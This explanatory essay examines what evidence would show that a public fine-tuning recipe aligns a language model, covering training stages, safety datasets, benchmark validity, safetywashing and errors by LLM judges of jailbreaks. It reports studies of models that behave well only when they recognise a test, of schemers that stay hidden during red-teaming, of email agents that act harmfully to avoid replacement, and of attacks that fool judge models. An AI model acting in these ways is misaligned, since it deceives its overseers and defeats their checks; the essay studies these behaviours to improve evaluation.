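# What evidence would show that a public fine-tuning recipe aligns a model

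## What a public alignment recipe contains and what is claimed for it

A public alignment recipe is a set of training data, with instructions for using it, that a research group puts online so that others can give a language model better values or safer behaviour. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The large AI companies mostly keep private the data they use to shape their assistants' behaviour, while university laboratories, nonprofits and independent researchers work publicly, usually on smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

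Most public recipes follow an outline that dates back at least to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). OpenAI chose sensitive topics, described how a model should behave on each, built a small dataset of examples and trained its models on them. It reported statistically significant improvements in behaviour, no loss of performance on other tasks, and a stronger effect in larger models.

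### How an assistant model is made

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the training text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with public weights and training data, gives a figure of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

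Midtraining continues pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality selection of text. Olmo 3's selection has 100 billion tokens, with extra mathematics, code and instructions. Alignment researchers also use this stage. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model on documents containing facts, rules or motivations that should influence its later behaviour. The documents look like ordinary articles and reports, not conversations between a user and an assistant.

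Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with example responses, making each response more probable given its prompt. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model R that scores responses. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is modelled as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The assistant is then trained to earn high scores. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It replaces R with β·log(p_new/p_old), where p_new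 is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, p_old is the probability it gave before training, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Paid annotators supplied the early comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes a growing reliance on models for this work, with developers instructing a model to answer according to stated objectives and pairing its answers with unguided ones.

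In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a simple check. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the developers compared answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases. No such check exists for kindness or honesty, so a recipe that uses reinforcement learning for values generally needs another model to score the responses. Some developers also repeat training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice.

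A public recipe could enter at any of these points, but the computing power required limits the choice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put one from-scratch training run for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 hours on an H100 AI chip. Most small groups therefore download a model that someone else trained and add a stage of their own, often to a finished assistant. A finished assistant has usually been through its developer's safety training, so the recipe alters the behavior that training produced. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids. It refused both before and after their training, but in a different tone afterwards.

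Most small groups use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing hardware than retraining the whole model. It freezes the starting model's weights and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) needed only two graphics processors to retrain a model of 35 billion parameters, because it trained only 0.16% of the weights.

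### What a release holds

The prompts in safety training data are often red-team prompts, questions that people wrote to provoke a harmful answer. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drew on a set of these that Anthropic had published. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant, answer each prompt several times. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict, since a careful step-by-step answer about making methamphetamine is helpful but extremely harmful. In the larger version of the dataset, the workers agreed about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only about 61% of the time on which answer was less harmful, so a model trained on these rankings learns from a noisy signal.

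Many newer releases include a constitution, a written list of traits or principles from which a model generates the training data. Those in Open Character Training are about ten first-person sentences long. A large model with the constitution in its instructions writes the preferred responses, and the small model to be trained writes the rejected ones without it. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, a single model answered each question, then criticised its answer against the constitution and rewrote it, in three rounds. Lambert, in *Lecture 13*, distinguishes a constitution in this sense, which is used to train the model, from a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave after training. Because a constitution is only an input to training, its quality is not evidence of how the trained model behaves.

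The settings matter as much as the data to anyone who wants to run the recipe. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives the settings for a three-stage character recipe on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a form that others could follow. The stages are 25 million tokens of synthetic documents, then 5,104 question-answer pairs, then 60 steps of reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own learning rate (how far one training step moves the weights), chosen after trying three values. Only 2,052 of the 5,104 pairs concern the constitution; the rest are mathematics and code. Baines and colleagues note, however, that methods of generating and mixing data vary widely from study to study and that the details are not always available.

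The released weights may be a complete model or only a LoRA adapter, which can't be used without the model it modifies. *κ-LoRA* (2026), a paper on the LoRA method, came with adapters only, so users have to download the Llama or Gemma model separately and accept its developer's licence. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) came with code, data, finished models and checkpoints saved during pretraining. The checkpoints let others see when a behaviour appeared. A typical release also includes a table of evaluation results, which is the evidence for the claim that the recipe aligns the model.

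### Who publishes recipes, and on what models

Refusal and harmlessness data have been around longest. The BeaverTails group at Peking University followed its first dataset with *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024), which adds severity grades to the labels. Some newer preference datasets focus more on whose values a model should reflect. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang et al. collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) bases its preference data on a multi-country values survey.

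Character data start from a constitution and are meant to shape a model's personality and manner as well as its safety. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert judges that the public literature had hardly explored this kind of training as of mid-2026, and adds that the same methods can instil any trait, good or bad. One of the eleven personas in Open Character Training is a saboteur that hides malice in its advice.

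A less direct method trains the model on synthetic documents instead of sample conversations. These are reports, articles and stories in which AI systems act well, and the theory is that the model will then expect AI assistants, including itself, to act that way. For *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that discuss a list of rules and the reasons behind them. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wrote documents that tie the idea of a helpful AI assistant to compassion for animals.

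| Release | Publisher | Training data | Parameters of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | Peking University | 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, with rankings | 7 billion |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues | Peking University and Infinigence-AI | 166,800 preference pairs | 7 and 8 billion |
| Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues | Cambridge, MATS, Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic | Preference pairs, then 12,000 transcripts per persona | 4 to 8 billion |
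| Alignment midtraining for animals, Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion Aligned Machine Learning | About 2,500 documents | 8 billion |
| Model Spec Midtraining, Li and colleagues | Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic | 41 million tokens of documents in one experiment, then conversations | 8 and 32 billion |
| Alignment Pretraining, Tice and colleagues | Geodesic Research and others | About 5.5 billion tokens of documents about aligned AI | 6.9 billion |
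| Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues | EPFL and others | Short first-person reflections in about 10% of pretraining documents | 1.7 and 3 billion |

Model size limits this work. Baines and colleagues set out to test midtraining at a larger scale than most reproducible studies had, and they went up to 110 billion parameters.

### The usual form of the claim

The claim nearly always consists of a score before training, a score after it, and some form of the word "aligned". The BeaverTails paper illustrates its result with a question about stealing from a grocery store. Alpaca-7B offers a plan for distracting the staff; after training, it answers that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences. Over the whole test, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers more harmless about 83% of the time, though the paper also reports cases where the trained model still helped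 with a harmful request. The best result in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper is a 94% win rate for harmlessness over the same model without the training. A note to the table uses "aligned model" for any model that has been through the procedure, regardless of its score.

Claims for synthetic documents are similar. Li and colleagues had models play a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced, and counted how often they did something harmful to prevent this. After training on both documents and example conversations, the rate fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Tice and colleagues report that misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and Minder and colleagues call their models "better aligned than the baselines across all axes".

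The animal compassion recipe is typical of what a small group can do. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write documents from a template, trained Llama 3.1 8B on them with LoRA, and wrote a benchmark of 26 questions on the treatment of animals. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and a model trained on question-answer pairs with similar content scored 40%. They also report better scores for compassion towards humans and no decline on standard tests of safety and ability.

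To conclude from figures like these that "this recipe aligns a model", a reader has to infer that the model did better on the test because training gave it the value, that it will act on that value in other situations and keep doing so, and that another model given the same training will turn out the same way. Each inference can be wrong, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh published enough about their work for an outsider to see where the reasoning might fail in their case.

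- Does the score measure the property? Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers as well as writing the documents, and the two researchers developed the benchmark alongside the training. A high score could partly reflect a way of talking about animals that this grader likes.
- Did the recipe cause the change? The document model saw 5.12 million tokens about compassion and its rival about 0.19 million. The paper itself says that the comparison is between whole training pipelines, so it cannot credit the document format alone.
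- Does the change carry over? The evidence on compassion towards humans comes from 15 questions, also of the group's own making. Answering questions about a dilemma is in any case a different task from acting in one.
- Does it last? The group's forum post bears the title *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*. In the later paper the advantage over question-answer training disappears after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.
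- Can others repeat it? The data and checkpoints are public, which is more than many groups offer. But the paper gives the number of documents as 2,500, 2,700 and 3,000 in different places, and someone who wanted to run the training again would have to find out which number goes with the 77%.

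## What the word "aligned" commits a claim to

The title *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* makes two claims that a benchmark score alone could not establish. "Durable" is a prediction about the model's behaviour after more training, and "compassion" is a statement about what the model cares about. "Aligned" is vaguer than either word. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) calls it an "empty signifier" that different parties have attached to different goals; the large developers usually mean that a model follows instructions and is helpful, harmless and honest. In a paper about a recipe, the word can carry any of five claims:

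1. The score claim: the model does better on the authors' own test after training than before.
2. The carry-over claim: it also behaves better in situations unlike the training examples and the test questions.
3. The robustness claim: the better behaviour holds when people write prompts meant to break it.
4. The durability claim: the better behaviour survives later training, including harmless training for some other purpose.
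5. The aims claim: training changed what the model is trying to achieve, and it behaves better for that reason.

The score claim does not imply any of the others. Carry-over does not strictly imply a better score either, because the starting model may already pass the test, leaving no room for improvement. Still, it would be odd for a recipe to improve behaviour everywhere except on its authors' test.

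Robustness and durability both presuppose some improvement but are otherwise independent. A jailbreak changes only the prompt, while later training changes the weights. A model might refuse to explain bomb-making however the question is phrased, then stop refusing after a few hours of fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts. Another might keep refusing plain requests after any amount of such fine-tuning, yet comply when asked to play a chemist in a film. A low attack success rate therefore does not establish durability, and a paper that tests only one of the two properties should not claim both.

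The aims claim is the broadest. A model that aims to reduce animal suffering should act accordingly wherever it notices that animals are affected and it can help. That predicts carry-over and considerable robustness but guarantees neither, since someone with good aims can still be tricked. It implies nothing about durability, because later training can change aims too. Conversely, a model could satisfy all four other claims for reasons unrelated to the value in question.

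### Hard cases

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, and no jailbreak will get anything out of it. Some scoring rules in use come close to rewarding this. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. "Better behaviour", in all five claims, therefore has to include helping with harmless requests.

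A model can also become safer just by losing ability. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same audit, measures how much of each multi-step harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, and it also recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or failed at them. For a model that has lost ability, the score claim is true, and so is the robustness claim, since nobody can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The aims claim is false, because the model would help with harmful tasks if it could. Removing dangerous knowledge may be sensible, but a publisher who has done it should say so instead of calling the model aligned.

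Some recipes train on documents about a constitution, and a model could learn to recite the constitution while ignoring it when it acts. If the test consists of questions about principles, the claim about that model's score would be true, but the result would not carry over to situations that call for action. In UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, the philosopher Joshua May draws a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the "facsimile problem", a term from Haas and colleagues, who wrote with May on how to test for competence.

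A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test (researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness") is harder to classify, because every check on carry-over or robustness is also a test, and the model could pass them all. The carry-over claim would still be false for this model, because the claim also covers ordinary use.

Finally, a model may be faithful to values that its users reject. Nothing in the five definitions rules out a recipe that robustly and durably instills a persona like Open Character Training's saboteur, so the claims make sense only relative to a stated target. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that many of the harms in AI safety exist only in relation to competing values and interests, and May and his co-authors think the world might need separate tests of moral competence for different cultures. Others can check whether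 a recipe makes a model follow ten specific sentences, but they can't check whether it "aligns" the model until someone specifies the target in this way.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as extraversion directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version, in which the property has to exist and differences in it have to cause the differences in test results.

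Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid, and each applies to a test of animal compassion. Content validity requires the questions to cover the whole subject, and 26 questions about farm animals would leave out pets, pests and wildlife. Predictive validity requires high-scoring models to treat animals' interests differently from low-scoring ones in actual use, for instance when planning a canteen menu. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of compassion (convergent validity), but not too closely with scores on tests of something else, such as fluent writing (discriminant validity).

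Few benchmarks come with evidence of this sort. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded how it defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions. Second reviewers repeated this for 46 articles, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate.

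About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but 48% of the definitions were contested, and "harmlessness" is one of the review's examples. About 61% of the benchmarks measured something made up of several parts, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Those estimates and tests matter a great deal for small recipes. On a 15-question test like the one Brazilek and Tidmarsh used for compassion towards humans, a single question is worth almost seven percentage points. The review covers only benchmarks that passed peer review at major conferences, and tests that a small group writes for its own recipe have usually had less scrutiny.

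*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* surveys 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which scenarios stand in for safety and numerical scores stand in for behaviour in those scenarios. In 143 of the 210 benchmarks, the model answers a single isolated message.

Stewart and colleagues tested HELM Safety, a widely used public leaderboard that averages results from five datasets, four of which plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of the four, the models already passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so the researchers concentrated on the fourth, HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 items. If HarmBench measured a single tendency to refuse, one number per model, together with the characteristics of each item, should predict which items the model passes. The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results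 and predicted the rest. The best version with one tendency had an error of 0.322, and a version with three had an error of 0.258. The three tendencies were refusing direct requests, refusing requests set in a longer context, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. This finding might not hold for models other than those 81. But 100 of the 398 items concern copyright, so fine-tuning a model only to stop reproducing protected text could raise its HarmBench score by as much as 25 points without making it less likely to help with a cyberattack.

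### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark might also be measuring general ability under the name of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue from four premises that many do.

1. A single number can summarise most of the differences in ability between language models. The researchers took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the set of weights, PC₁, for which the weighted sum of the columns varies most from model to model. That sum, B·PC₁, is each model's capabilities score, and it accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table.
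2. A safety benchmark that ranks models in much the same order as the capabilities score is probably measuring ability. The researchers turned every safety score so that higher meant safer, then computed its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares two rankings and gives 100% when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. Ordinary ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything under 40% as low.
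3. Many safety benchmarks correlate strongly. By the researchers' count, around half of them do.
4. Developers make their models more capable anyway. Scores on these benchmarks will therefore rise without any work on safety, and a developer can present a bigger model as a safer one, which is what the researchers mean by safetywashing.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
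|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversational answers that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
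| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The more capable models in this table resemble the model that recites its constitution. They knew more about ethics and were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while tests of propensity (what a model tends to do) may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

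*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), summarised the work. One commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe how developers happened to build past models. If newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, the two scores will rise together even if ability contributes nothing to safety. The post's first author, adamk, agreed that the correlations don't show causation and that they depend on the choice of models.

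The objection is stronger for recipes, because the usual comparison is between one model before training and the same model after it. Ren and colleagues report in *Safetywashing* that the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes, correlates at 95.5% with plain accuracy across chat models. But they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues more generally that a benchmark can usefully detect the effect of a particular intervention even when it is a poor label for a broad ability. *Safetywashing* cautions that people stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a reasonable worry about a research field, but it doesn't apply to a before-and-after comparison that did hold the model fixed. Such a comparison still needs a check that the recipe's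 data didn't simply make the model more capable.

The other objection came from nostalgebraist, who asked why correlation should matter more than slope, which is how much the safety score rises with ability. Suppose every model scores between 60 and 62 on a safety test, in exact order of ability. The correlation is 100%, yet a recipe that takes a model from 61 to 75 has achieved a gain that extra ability did not give any of the other models. adamk largely accepted this and said the paper had used correlation mainly as a standard figure across all benchmarks.

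Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in capabilities scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Ren and colleagues likewise found that, among base models, the capabilities score had a 96.5% correlation with training compute. A safety benchmark that correlates with the capabilities score may therefore reflect anything that comes with size, possibly including the care a well-funded developer takes over its largest models.

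Later studies, mostly using tests of what models do as agents, have found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a model's rating on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, though the uncertainty range included −0.44. The scoring rule also mattered. R-Judge's F1 score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 among the first nine models the group tested.

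These results support shash42's objection, since a correlation that changes this much with the choice of models can hardly be a fixed property of the benchmark. They do less to challenge the original findings, where the strongest correlations came from tests of knowledge and answer quality, and tests of conduct had low or negative ones. If the evidence for a recipe is a higher score on TruthfulQA or MT-Bench, a gain in ability has to be ruled out as the cause. This is less of a concern when the evidence is a drop in blackmail.

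Safety benchmarks also disagree with one another, so switching to a different one doesn't settle the matter. Wang and colleagues found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark hardly generalised to others. AgentHarm did agree with a separate jailbreak test, at 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both count compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence about compliance, not safety in general.

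### Conduct and aims

It isn't obvious what it would take for a language model to have aims. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assess whether such models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking at the models' internal representations and dispositions to act. On this approach, to claim that a model has an aim is to claim that something inside it represents the goal and that the model is disposed to act on it, a disposition that behavioural tests sample.

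Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of such tests can establish whether a model is aligned. A test procedure can single out one hypothesis about a model's alignment only if no rival hypothesis gives the same probabilities for all possible test data. Suppose a model can detect that it is being tested. For any model that behaves well everywhere, there could then be another that behaves well when it detects a test and differently otherwise, and the two would produce identical test data. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B into a model of this kind. It complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit, and less reliably when the evaluation was only implied.

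The proof is about certainty. Any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis, in medicine as in AI, but people still learn from observations by asking which hypothesis makes those observations more likely. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests are informative and calls them "necessary but insufficient".

*Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives rough numbers for how informative a clean red-teaming result is. In its example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is a "schemer", meaning that it intentionally tries to subvert safety measures. The developer then searches hard for inputs that make the model misbehave. If a clean result were 20 times likelier from an honest model than from a schemer, it would lower the 20% to about 1%.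 The essay suggests that a factor of 2 is more realistic, because a capable schemer would also take care to look clean, and a clean result would then lower the probability only to 11%. The factor of 2 is a judgement, not an experimental finding. Even so, the essay argues convincingly that catching a model in flagrant sabotage could be very strong evidence about its aims, while failing to catch it is weak evidence.

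That argument depends on a model that can plan a deception and carry it out reliably. Most public recipes produce models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are unlikely to be able to do this, so their good behaviour should count for more. But the model may still have learned a habit tied to the wording of test questions. Such a habit needs no planning, and Santos-Grueiro's 3-billion-parameter model came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

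Some proposed tests use behaviour alone to gather evidence about a model's reasons. May and his co-authors suggest changing one detail of a moral problem at a time. For example, lying to one's spouse becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. If a model's answer changes with the party but not with the day, that is some evidence that the model is following the considerations that matter. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes putting a model under sustained pressure and then removing the pressure. A model with a settled disposition should return to appropriate conduct on its own, whereas a merely compliant one should settle into whatever behaviour the evaluation had rewarded. If both recover in the same way, the test does not distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro's result still applies to both proposals, but each would rule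 out some rival explanations that a fixed list of questions does not.

The alternative is to look inside the model. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such information probably couldn't persuade many people by itself. On this view, even a well-supported method for reading a model's internal states would need support from behaviour that people can understand, though the method might help them find that behaviour. The essay is about proving misalignment, but someone trying to prove alignment would face at least as much doubt.

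Whether a user needs the aims claim depends on the use. A company that runs a small model to answer customers' questions can test it on similar questions and read the logs. It needs carry-over to its own setting, robustness if strangers can type into the system, and durability if it plans to fine-tune the model further. Knowing the model's aims would add little. May and his co-authors consider higher-stakes uses, such as deciding who receives a donated organ, and argue that competence is probably the "best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Nobody can test every case such a system will meet, so its reasons matter as a guide to how it will act in untested ones. This argument values aims because they predict conduct, so it helps a user only if somebody can establish the aims more securely than the conduct, which no one can yet do for a language model. For systems that could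 do serious damage, Redwood Research would rather base the case for safety on a model's inability to cause harm, or on outside controls that would stop it, and neither requires anyone to know the model's aims.

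## Whether the scores can be trusted

A publisher can choose a test that fits the claim, run it correctly and still report a misleading score. The judge may misgrade answers, the test may be too close to the training data, or the model may behave differently because it recognises the test. The usual comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning gives some protection, because an error that stays the same in both can hide part of a real improvement but can't easily create a false one. If the recipe itself changes the error, however, the comparison can show an improvement that isn't real.

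### Errors by the judge

The crudest judge is a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a successful attack. More often the judge is a language model, which receives the request, the response and instructions, and returns a yes, a no or a score. StrongREJECT, a common choice, returns a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how far the response complies and how specific and convincing it is. The researcher picks a cut-off, such as 0.5, and reports the share of responses above it as the attack success rate.

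Researchers don't agree on what should count as a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria used in seven studies. One study looked only for refusal phrases, another asked a model whether the response directly answered the request, and another scored violations of OpenAI's usage policy from 1 to 5.

To check a judge, researchers compare its output with human labels on a sample of the same responses. Accuracy is a poor guide when most responses are refusals, because if 10% are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. It is better to measure the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, separately from the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of harmful ones that it misses. For judges that give scores, researchers also use AUROC, the probability that a random harmful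 response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Judges tend to do well in these checks, but the checks seldom use the strange text that jailbreaks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) did use it. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept only responses that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By that standard 1,437 of the responses were harmful, or about 22%, although StrongREJECT had flagged every one. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

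The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model in several public recipes, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The 0.48 came from an attack that uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, so it may find prompts that fool judges instead of prompts that get harmful answers. A recipe that uses a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning may similarly train the model to fool the judge.

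The near-chance accuracy applies only to the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so a judge's verdicts on a whole test may still be useful. By keeping only those responses, the researchers removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and any harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed. The study therefore gives no estimate of StrongREJECT's false negative rate. For a model under attack, though, the difficult responses that remain can make up much of the reported success rate.

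Repeated attempts add to the problem, because evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one attempt. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 independent attempts, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear broken 63% of the time. Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 times, looked like the strongest attack in one of the paper's comparisons. It was the weakest once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful). They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before concluding that an attack worked.

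Better judges are possible. Huang and colleagues combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods, sent the 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini, discarded the refusals and labelled 330 responses. Their judge splits each response into chunks, extracts those relevant to the original question, and refines the extract until its quality stops improving. A model then gives a verdict based only on the extract. The judge matched the human labels on 321 of the 330 responses (97.27%).

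That is impressive, but the responses all came from one model, and the people who designed the judge also wrote the labelling rule. Their rule counts a response as a successful attack only if it is complete, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful. Half of a poison recipe with a warning attached would therefore be a failed attack under their rule but harmful in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The judge's designers also trained a cheaper judge with 7 billion parameters on the first judge's verdicts, so it has probably learned some of the first judge's mistakes.

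### How judge errors distort a comparison

A recipe changes how a model writes, and a judge may react to the writing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an opening apology alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests both before and after training, but the recipe has taught it to begin by expressing concern. Before training, the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and flags 15% of the harmless ones. After training, it misses 40% and flags 5%.

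| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers out of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 12 | 4 |
| Reported rate of harm | 30% | 16% |
| Reported rate multiplied by precision | 18% | 12% |
| Rate corrected for both kinds of error | 20% | 20% |

The reported rate almost halves, and the model is no safer. If the judge's error rates had stayed at 10% and 15%, this could not have happened. For a true rate p, the judge reports a rate of

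r = FPR + p·(1 − FNR − FPR).

If the judge's error rates are constant, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.75. A true fall from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 45% to 30%, which understates the recipe's effect.

Solving the formula for p gives the correction in the last row of the table:

p = (r − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed, so the corrected scores in this example still show an improvement. To correct for both errors, people need to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers, separately for the model before and after training.

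This takes many human labels, because missed harms are rare among unflagged answers. In the example, labelling 100 of the trained model's unflagged answers would leave an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. If the judge is close to guessing, 1 − FNR − FPR is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies sampling error. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, although people disagree about which answers are safe, as the BeaverTails crowdworkers did. Two people can read all the answers to a 26-question benchmark, which gives small groups an advantage.

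Adding more judges is easier but helps only to a limited extent, because judges can make the same mistakes. For some HarmBench requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Agreement between measures of harmfulness

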